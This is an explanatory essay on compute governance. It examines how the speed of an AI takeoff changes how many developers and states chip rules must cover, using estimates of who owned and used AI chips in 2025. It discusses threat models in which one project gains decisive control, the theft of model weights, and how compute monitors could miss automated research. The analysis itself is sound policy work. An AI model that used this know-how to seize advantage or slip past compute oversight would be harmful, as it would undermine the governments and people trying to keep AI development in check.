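# How takeoff speed changes how many actors AI compute rules must cover

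## Takeoff speed, AI chips and the rules that apply to them

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computer chips on which developers train and run it. "Compute" means processing work, or the capacity to do it. Governments already limit the export of AI chips, pay for public supercomputers and require reports on very large training projects. The number of companies and states that compute rules must cover depends partly on how quickly AI improves once it matches human ability. If the leading developer moves far ahead within months, rules that bind one or two companies may be enough. If the improvement takes years, many others may reach the same level, and a rule that leaves them out achieves less.

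### Takeoff, frontier and lag

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers usually expect feedback to drive it, with AI helping to build better AI. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts with a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI system and so slightly shortens the next product cycle. A more advanced system might do 5% or 50%, and one that could do anything humans do would do all of it. Its owner could run millions of copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues think this feedback could compress years of advances into months or less, though they call the evidence preliminary (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

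Writers disagree about what counts as a slow takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, gave a slow takeoff decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. For chip rules, it matters most whether legislators, inspectors and chip factories have time to act, so here a fast takeoff means one that lasts from days to about a year, and a slow takeoff means one that lasts several years or more. For example, a takeoff would be fast if a company had a human-level system in January 2028 and a vastly superhuman one that October, but slow if the second system arrived only in 2034.

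CeSIA separates the speed of a takeoff from its polarity, meaning how concentrated power is among AI systems. A situation is unipolar if one developer or state is far ahead, and multipolar if several have comparable AI. A fast takeoff is not unipolar by definition, since two rivals could go through one at the same time. However, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

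The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given time. In 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds; by September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, they could complete tasks that take hours to days. A developer's lag is the time it needs to reach the level the leader has today. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download lag the best closed models by four months. Because lag is a length of time, four months can mean a small difference in ability or a very large one, depending on how much the leader improves in the meantime.

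### How to measure compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. The total used to train a model is the usual measure of its training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, for example, placed duties on companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) knew of no public model above that threshold when they wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but they found that the training compute of notable models had been doubling about every six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its definitions still illustrate how such rules work.

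The same order also set a threshold for speed, as distinct from total operations, and applied to groups of chips able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A group exactly at that threshold, at full rated speed, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training would take longer because chips in use run below their rated maximum.

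Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative world total above 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that count to 8 January 2026 and reports that the chips need more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

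These counts are estimates because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, and most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The database also counts chips at delivery, which may be some time before they run in a data centre. A regulator who wanted to know how many chips are already running would need better records than the public has.

A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so they can work on one task. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster with 20,000 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

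### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Anyone with a published algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips, by contrast, can't give the same processing time to two users, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. Inspectors can count chips and check their specifications. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they take up a lot of space and need a lot of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

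They add a fourth property, the concentration of the supply chain, which is complex but depends at several key steps on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Those shares are now several years old, and Epoch AI also tracks chips designed by Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Still, a newcomer cannot quickly replace ASML or TSMC, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

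The case has weak points, several of which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A satellite image may show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. Some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The most important limit for takeoff speed is that the supply chain gives governments leverage only over chips that have not yet been made or shipped, so an order to TSMC has no effect on a chip already running in Texas.

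### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues assign three functions to compute governance. One is visibility, the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. A government can gain it by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report very large computing jobs, or through an international register of AI chips that records every change of owner.

Allocation means changing who has compute to influence what gets built, when and by whom. Examples include the US and British programmes that give academics access to AI supercomputers, and export controls, which take access away. Sastry and colleagues also count changes to the overall pace of AI progress as allocation.

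Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. A cloud company could shut down an offending system at a regulator's request. More speculative proposals would build restrictions into the hardware, such as physical limits on how many chips a buyer can network together, or controls that require several parties to approve a risky training run. The functions overlap in practice, since a state can use allocation to enforce a rule by withholding chips from those who break it.

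*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) divides the subject differently, into setting the rules, ensuring compliance and checking whether it occurred. It favors enforcement that comes before any violation, and compares this to payroll tax, which employers withhold before paying employees.

### What a rule can attach to

Two rules with the same purpose can apply to quite different parties, depending on what the legal duty attaches to. There are five main options.

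Rules can apply to the sale of new chips. Since October 2022, the United States has prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. It defines those chips partly by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington calculated that the H100 and the newer H200 exceeded the thresholds then in force almost tenfold. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under them. A sales rule puts the burden on a handful of sellers, so it is relatively cheap to administer, although smuggling and resale raise the cost. It does not govern what a lawful buyer later does with the chips.

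A rule can instead apply to training runs above a certain size. The 2023 order required companies to notify the government about any run above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Such a rule misses progress that doesn't require a large run. For example, developers can improve a finished model through further training, which typically takes far less compute than the original run.

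Chan and colleagues would place stronger reporting and audit duties on companies whose systems are at the frontier of automated AI research, or above a set level of ability at it. Because these duties apply to the company, they cover internal work that outsiders would not otherwise see. This matters because developers use their newest systems internally first. Chip ownership is a poor guide to which companies qualify, since many developers rent their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute developers use from the compute they own for this reason.

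If the duty applies to the cluster, it falls on whoever possesses the machines, which may be a cloud company that develops no AI. The 2023 order required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, with fast internal connections, in a single data centre. Because of the single-site condition, a developer that linked two smaller sites might have had nothing to report, even though Sastry and colleagues count chips in several places as one cluster if they work as a single system.

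Finally, a rule can govern the use of chips already running. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already hold much of the necessary information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for them to track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. Electricity use is another signal, since large training runs draw high power for long periods. But climate simulations do too, and the same paper found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. A monitor designed to recognise training might well miss automated research, because much of that research would consist of copies of a finished model at work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways to pause specific AI research workloads, which would require someone to be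 able to identify them.

### Coverage, cost and purpose

A compute rule's coverage is the set of firms, states, models or clusters that have duties under it. The number covered matters less than who is missing. A rule for two companies covers the whole frontier if no one else is near it, but a treaty with a hundred members does not if the leading developer works in a country that did not join.

Inspectors' salaries are only the most visible burden of enforcement. Developers also have to reveal commercially sensitive information, and Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator who collected it would become an unusually attractive target for spies. They recommend exempting small-scale computing from the rules, partly to protect privacy. Chan and colleagues point out that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

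Compute rules can serve several purposes, some of which tolerate gaps in coverage better than others. Requiring joint approval for large training runs could prevent a development outright, if nobody could evade the requirement. Export controls are more likely to delay a rival than to stop it. Reporting duties help monitor developers. The most ambitious purpose is to coordinate a pause, in which all the relevant developers stop together and can check that the others have stopped. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls its version a "Compute Pause Button". A monitoring scheme that misses one developer still yields information about the rest, but a single uncovered developer near the frontier could give every participant in a pause a reason to abandon it.

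### A takeoff of eight months and a takeoff of six years

If takeoff lasts eight months, the leading developer would work almost entirely with chips it could already use, because new factories and data centres take years to build. A law proposed in the first month would probably take effect after the events it was meant to govern, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance. One or two companies might make all the important decisions, so a rule could apply to very few parties and still cover the frontier, provided it applied to their existing chips and inspectors already had access.

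If the takeoff lasts six years, manufacturers will sell several new generations of chips before it ends. Epoch AI notes that sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all existing computing power. If that growth continued, a sales rule could have covered most of the chips in use at the end of the takeoff. Legislators would also have time to correct a bad threshold. But more developers and states would have time to approach the frontier, and better algorithms would allow computers that no regulator tracks to do what once required a large cluster.

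## Why a faster takeoff may leave fewer developers at the frontier

A faster takeoff reduces the number of developers at the frontier only if they reach human-level AI at different times. If ten companies reached it in the same week, ten takeoffs would begin together, whether each lasted eight months or six years. The usual argument therefore compares the duration of a takeoff with the lag between one developer and the next.

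### The argument from lags

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. He argued that if a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts, because rivals are seldom that close behind. If it lasts decades, several projects could go through takeoffs at once. For takeoffs of intermediate length, either outcome is possible. As a rough guide to how far apart AI projects might be, he looked at the gaps between nations in developing nuclear weapons and rockets, which were often years long.

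A leader also needs some way to pull ahead. In Bostrom's account, as *Superintelligence 6* explains, it begins to do so around the "crossover", the point after which much of a system's improvement comes from the system's own work. *Superintelligence 7*, from Katja Grace's online reading group on the book (Grace 2014), adds that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If so, a project has little chance of breaking away until its own AI does most of its research, and the lags that matter are the ones that exist at that moment.

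In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then at Oxford, expected a slow takeoff to be more multipolar because companies that built human-level AI commercially would probably license copies of it, and because competitors would have time to develop comparable systems. The second reason matters more for counting developers, since a customer can license a system without being able to build the next one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether a multipolar outcome would be better overall, but they thought it would probably stay closer to the existing balance of power for a while and would be less exposed to the failure or treachery of a single system.

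### A worked count

In this invented example, six developers lag the leader by 1, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 24 months. Each of the seven goes through the same takeoff once it reaches the starting point. A developer begins before the leader finishes if its lag is shorter than the takeoff. Counting the leader, a two-month takeoff therefore includes two developers, a 12-month takeoff includes five, and a 36-month takeoff includes all seven. The 12-month takeoff excludes the developer that is 12 months behind because it starts on the day the leader finishes.

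However, a developer can have started and still be far behind the frontier. A stricter test would measure how far each developer has got. One possible measure is effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose effective compute doubles twelve times at a steady rate during a takeoff, and a developer remains comparable to the leader while its effective compute is within a factor of ten of the leader's.

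| Length of takeoff | Time per doubling | Developers that have started when the leader finishes | Developers within a factor of ten of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 days | 2 | 1 |
| 12 months | 1 month | 5 | 3 |
| 36 months | 3 months | 7 | 5 |

In the two-month takeoff, a developer only one month behind is six doublings short, so the leader is 64 times ahead. A seven-month lag puts a developer behind by a factor of 128 in the twelve-month takeoff but only about five in the 36-month one. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and nobody knows how large a gap would let one developer dominate another. But any fixed factor gives the same pattern, as long as the lags and the total improvement stay the same.

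The result depends heavily on how far developers lag behind the leader. Even a two-month takeoff would include all seven developers if they were within two weeks of one another, while a three-year takeoff would include only the leader if the runner-up were four years behind. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as estimated, open-model developers would take part in a twelve-month takeoff but miss a two-month one.

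### Whether a lead grows or shrinks

The table keeps each lag fixed, but a lead could also compound. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project might pull far ahead even if AI developed like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the past 300 years one state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Leads of that size are fairly normal in technology. He put the chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

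Kokotajlo argued that a project would not have to out-invent the rest of the world to pull ahead, in response to the objection that no project could. A project that keeps its own discoveries secret can combine them with everything its rivals publish, so it may have more ideas to work with than anyone else even if it produces only a small share of them. Having more ideas speeds up its research, which widens the gap.

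Kokotajlo later decided that this argument was wrong, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 1,200 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a month. The rival is a year behind. If AI then makes everyone's research ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a month and needs only about five weeks to gain 1,200. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 12,000 secret ideas. Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, which stay three seconds apart while the distance between them grows. If most ideas are public, a strong wind pushes both cars and the gap in seconds shrinks. He concluded that a widely shared takeoff inherently makes it much harder for one project to dominate, though he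 still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to do so.

The correction removes one reason to expect lags to lengthen, but a lag of constant length could still be harmful. When a commenter suggested that domination might depend on the lead in ideas after all, Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a simple model of how a constant lag can produce a widening gap. Two economies follow the same growth curve, and one has a head start of *c* years. If the follower's size after *t* years is e^(t^n), the leader's is e^((t+c)^n), and the ratio between them is e^((t+c)^n − t^n). When *n* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. When *n* is larger, the growth rate rises over time and so does the ratio. For example, if *n* is 2 and the follower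 stays six months behind, the leader is about 1.3 times as large at the outset, 3.5 times after a year and 9.5 times after two years.

A takeoff can also begin slowly and end quickly. AI systems might transform much of the economy over several years while people still did most AI research, and progress might accelerate sharply only after AI took over that work. Small differences between the leading developers could then grow large in the final months. For several developers to remain comparable to the end, something such as a shortage of chips for experiments might have to limit the pace even after full automation.

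Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a middle position in Grace's reading group. He agreed that a very fast change in ability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world, but without such a change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A project with a budget of a billion dollars that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest share of world output. He also thought that a company that came to dominate the economy might well have many of its assets taken by force. These arguments cast doubt on world domination, which requires much more than being alone at the frontier. A company could be years ahead of every competitor and still have to obey a government that could cut off its electricity. In that case, a rule covering only that company would be sufficient and enforceable.

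### When a slow takeoff still has few developers

Followers need money and chips as well as time. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier companies are already deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. If the training compute of leading models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold over a six-year takeoff. Assuming for illustration that the price of a given amount of compute halved every two years, the cost of a leading training run would still rise about 500-fold, for example from $1 billion to $500 billion. Very few companies or states could afford that.

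Even the leading developer probably couldn't afford such rapid growth in spending for long. Once that growth slowed, the frontier would advance more slowly and followers could catch up, so high costs limit the number of developers at the frontier mainly while those costs are still rising.

Automated research gives another advantage to whoever owns the most chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. With equally good software, a rival with a tenth of the chips could run roughly a tenth of the automated workforce, so it might fall further behind even if it began the takeoff on the same day as the leader.

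Better algorithms, by contrast, let more developers reach any given ability, because they lower the cost of reproducing it. A slow takeoff could therefore leave two companies at the frontier and fifty others that can match the frontier of two years earlier. How many of these companies a rule must cover depends on the danger it is meant to address. If only the newest systems are dangerous, the rule needs to cover only the two at the frontier. If systems become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, the number of companies it must cover keeps growing after the first one passes that level.

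### When a fast takeoff still has many

A trained model is a set of files, so anyone who copies them catches up with the developer for the moment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the leading developer could lose a substantial part of its lead if someone stole its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or even through a less ambitious operation. This is one reason it is unclear whether an intelligence explosion would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. AI might help developers secure their systems well enough to stop such attacks, but nobody yet knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

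Some evidence counts against Kokotajlo's original argument. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States. But the comparison probably understates the value of stealing AI. A bomb design is of little use without enriched uranium or plutonium and the plants to make them, whereas a thief may already own the chips needed to run a stolen model. The number of chips would still limit how many copies the thief could run and how quickly it could improve them. In the twelve-month takeoff above, a thief that copied the leader's model halfway through and then made no further progress would finish behind by a factor of 64. To keep up, it would have to steal the model again or do a good deal of research itself.

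Alexander (2025), in *My takeaways from AI 2027*, expects open-source models to lag too far behind the leading systems in a one-year takeoff to act as a check on them. This is plausible if developers publish only old models, but it would not hold if a leading company or a disgruntled employee released a current one.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring that some tests and uses of automated research systems take place on isolated networks, partly to stop anyone from extracting the models. They also suggest that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power. These aims conflict because good security means a rule has to cover fewer parties and makes a pause easier to arrange, but it also protects the lead of whichever company the rule is supposed to restrain.

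### Software, chips and the whole industrial base

So far the developers have needed only their own staff and chips. A takeoff that depended on new chips or new factories would give power to other companies and states, including some that develop no advanced AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or, with the help of robots, build more chip factories. Forethought expects automation to reach software first and factories last. If the software loop is enough by itself, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates without more chips. Otherwise progress may accelerate only after AI automates chip design, or the whole industrial chain from mines to factories.

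| What AI must improve | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls it | Countries most likely involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (months) | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | United States |
| Software and chip technology | Changing factories and making new chips (many months) | About 75% | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands |
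| Software, chip technology and chip production | Building factories (years) | About 90% | Owners of chips and algorithms, the chip supply chain and much of heavy industry | Those countries, China, the Gulf states and many others |

Forethought calls its numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. They are the chances that progress speeds up after full automation, so they can't be used to predict which of the three explosions will happen first. The amount of room for improvement is even less certain. Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. If ability kept rising with effective compute as it has recently, that would amount to roughly four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

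The table also connects speed to the distribution of power without relying on lags. A company that needs only better software can proceed with the chips it has, and Forethought thinks power could end up concentrated in one country or even one company. If the company needs better chips every year, Taiwan and the Netherlands can slow it down even without an AI developer of their own. If it needs a hundred new factories, it also needs land, energy and construction workers, which favours countries that can expand their industry quickly. Forethought mentions China and Saudi Arabia, and suspects that authoritarian states may have an advantage because they can approve construction faster.

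These countries would not necessarily have frontier AI. The Dutch government could have a veto over new lithography machines while two American companies owned every advanced model. The parties that can enforce compute rules may therefore differ from those that must obey them. In an intelligence explosion that needs new chips, a handful of governments in the supply chain could enforce a rule against developers anywhere who depend on that supply chain. In a software explosion, those governments would have little to withhold.

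A takeoff might also change type partway through. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, a rapid software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, and further progress has to wait for chips and factories. One or two companies could dominate the early months, and a wide group of suppliers could regain influence afterwards. In another, the software explosion is a thousand times larger and produces technology good enough to shorten the delays in making chips. The company that emerged from it might be able to replace or pressure some of its suppliers, so the broad distribution in the last row of the table would be less secure than it looks.

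### Four situations for a compute rule

If takeoff is fast and there are few developers, compute rules need to cover only a few actors, provided inspectors already have access to the leaders' existing clusters. But other states might act before an inspection takes place. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to the first atomic bombs. A state that expected its rival to have them within a year could surrender or attempt a desperate attack on the rival's program. A rule that covered the leading company would not remove that danger if foreign governments had no reason to trust the rule.

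A fast takeoff with many developers would be much harder to govern. Regulators would have weeks or months to deal with several companies at once, perhaps in several countries, and with anyone who had stolen a model. Rules that applied only to a list of companies drawn up in advance could miss a thief. Rules for large computing clusters would work better, because a thief would still need chips to run many copies of the model, but cloud companies would have to be able to recognise the work and stop it quickly. Security requirements for model weights would also help, since each theft they prevented would leave regulators one fewer party to find.

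With few developers and a slow takeoff, a government could supervise each company closely at modest total cost, and controls on chip sales would have time to take effect. A compute threshold that rose with the frontier would keep the number of regulated companies small. But it would also release companies from their duties once they fell behind the leaders, even if their models could by then cause serious harm.

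A slow takeoff with many developers requires compute rules with the widest coverage and the most administration. Chip registers, export licences and international inspections have time to take effect, but over that time smuggling, political change or a state's refusal to join could undermine them. Such failures would matter most for an agreement to pause AI development.

Governments may have some choice about which of these situations they face. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended pushing towards a slow takeoff where possible, because it would leave far more time for safety work. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, made a more specific proposal. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research.

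The result depends heavily on who has to slow down. Suppose a rule stretches the twelve-month takeoff in the example to 36 months. If it slows all seven developers equally from the start, their lags also triple, and five of them still begin before the leader finishes. If it slows only the leader, the others keep to their twelve-month schedule. The developer that was a month behind then finishes in month 13, and four more finish by month 24, while the leader finishes in month 36.

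## Who owned and used the world's AI chips at the end of 2025

To slow down a particular developer, a government has to know who owns the chips that developer uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably used more AI compute than any other developer, but it owned almost none of it. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates ownership and use separately.

### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are called hyperscalers because they run the largest data centres. All except Meta rent chips to other companies. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

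Most AI chips come from Nvidia, so estimating who owns them mainly means dividing up Nvidia's sales. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that revenue among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates and checks the results against each company's capital spending. It also raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3% to 6%, because large buyers probably pay less per chip. It assigns Google's and Amazon's custom chips to those companies, and all of Huawei's chips to China. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialised cloud companies known as neoclouds, discloses enough about its data centres for a direct estimate of about 850,000 H100-equivalents.

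"Owner" has a loose meaning in these figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, and attributes some data centres to a technology company even where outside investors own part of them. A law would need a stricter definition, but if it put duties on whoever holds legal title, some of those duties could fall on an investment vehicle with no engineers and no knowledge of how the chips are used.

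### The users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers. Its figures include chip use for research, training and inference (running finished models). SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's AI developer and now belongs to SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
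| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Data on its two main sites |

The OpenAI figure is one of the more reliable ones. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated how many chips that would run by assuming that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia had been selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a very close result, 1.64 million.

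The main number behind Anthropic's figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. OpenAI had some reason to make Anthropic look small, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even lower figure.

Epoch AI estimated Google DeepMind's compute by taking the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assuming that 69% were running, and assigning 46% of those to DeepMind. The 46% is based partly on a statement by Google's finance chief that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI admits that the rest of the basis for that figure is largely guesswork.

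These intervals are wide enough to leave a regulator unsure which developers a rule would cover. A rule for developers using more than a million H100-equivalents would almost certainly have covered OpenAI and DeepMind and left out SpaceXAI. It would probably have covered Anthropic, but based on public estimates, Meta was about as likely to be above the threshold as below it. A regulator could settle such cases only by requiring developers to report their compute use.

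The estimates also help indicate how many developers were near the frontier. OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, which is a real advantage in automating research but hardly a decisive one.

The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The five labs' share would then be 38% or 51%, respectively. But a longer delay would also lower the labs' total, because the estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend on how many of their parent companies' chips are running. So Epoch AI's conclusion that the five labs probably used less than half of the world total seems right, though their share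 may not have been far below half.

### Rules for cloud companies, labs or both

Competitors can rent each other's chips without moving them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first large data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and has agreed to rent 110,000 processors from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

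A rule for cloud companies would apply to few companies, and they could cut off a customer who broke it. But a cloud company knows little about a customer's research plans. The rule's coverage would also depend heavily on how it defined a cloud company. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute in 2025 and rented none of it out, and SpaceX began renting to Anthropic only in 2026. In 2025, a rule for companies that rent chips to others would have missed both, as well as the half of Google's machine-learning compute that Google used itself.

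A rule for labs would cover their internal research, and a regulator could manage to supervise five labs, but those labs used less than half of the chips. A new developer could rent a large block of the remaining chips without being covered by the rule until someone added that developer to the list. Ordering one lab to stop would not take its chips out of use, because the cloud company would have a strong incentive to rent them to another customer, possibly the lab's closest rival.

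If both chip owners and chip users had duties, a regulator could compare the compute a lab declares with what its suppliers bill. This should work fairly well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. But Google, Meta and SpaceX each own most of the chips their labs use, and those labs accounted for about half of the five labs' compute. For these three, the regulator would need evidence from outside the corporate group, such as Nvidia's delivery records or electricity bills.

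A law would also have to decide whose compute to count when one company runs another's model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own chips. Epoch AI says these chips might amount to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, but leaves them out of its estimate because OpenAI neither paid for nor controlled them. It includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, which does pay for them. Without a single convention, the law would count some chips twice and miss others.

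### What the other chips were doing

If about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, roughly 10 million were outside the five labs. Nobody has a full breakdown of how these were used, but likely uses include smaller language-model developers, inference for open-weight models, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI labs, and how much compute those labs use is unknown.

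How much of this compute could be redirected to frontier AI depends on the task. A large training run needs many chips with fast connections between them. Experiments and copies of a finished model can run on smaller groups of chips, so scattered chips would be more useful for automated research than for training one huge model.

Recommender systems may be the easiest workload to displace. Meta used roughly half of its running chips for them, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Many of these systems are large transformers, like chatbots, and run on similar hardware. Meta could have nearly doubled its lab's compute by reassigning these chips. That would have put at risk an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year, but a company that expected to win a takeoff might accept the risk.

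The labs have a similar reserve in the compute they use for inference. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, so it could have doubled its research compute by cutting off around a billion users. That would be expensive, particularly since demand for inference appears to be growing much faster than supply (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Smaller developers and neoclouds would have to be bought out. Their cloud contracts often run for years, though a single deal, for Colossus 1, moved about 280,000 H100-equivalents to a new user. Chips that serve open-weight models could change hands in the same way, but they are probably too dispersed to be much use for a single training run. Some owners might refuse to sell at any price. About 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI" projects, which are meant to make countries other than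 the United States less dependent on foreign AI. A government backing such a project would be unlikely to let an American lab take it over.

Chinese companies' recorded purchases came to just over a million H100-equivalents, about as many as Meta's lab used. Beijing could in principle direct all these chips to one developer, but they belong to many companies, and the rated speed of Huawei's chips may overstate their performance. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

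The recorded purchases also leave out smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, which would raise the Chinese share of the world total to between 7% and 13%. Both counts omit chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to a later estimate from customs records, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, regardless of who owns the chips. An American law for data centres in the United States could therefore cover most of the world's AI compute, including chips that foreign companies rent there.

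### How quickly a rule on new chips takes effect

A rule that applies only to chips sold after a certain date at first covers none of the installed stock. Its coverage then depends on how fast the stock grows. If the stock multiplies by *g* each year and nobody retires a chip, the rule covers a share of 1 − 1/*g*^*t* after *t* years. The stock roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, the rule would cover 31% of the stock after four months, half after seven and a half months, and 89% after two years.

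These figures count chips when they are sold. The table also allows for a three-month delay before they run, and for slower growth.

| Assumption | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock triples each year | 31% | 67% | 89% |
| The same, but chips start running three months after sale | 9% | 56% | 85% |
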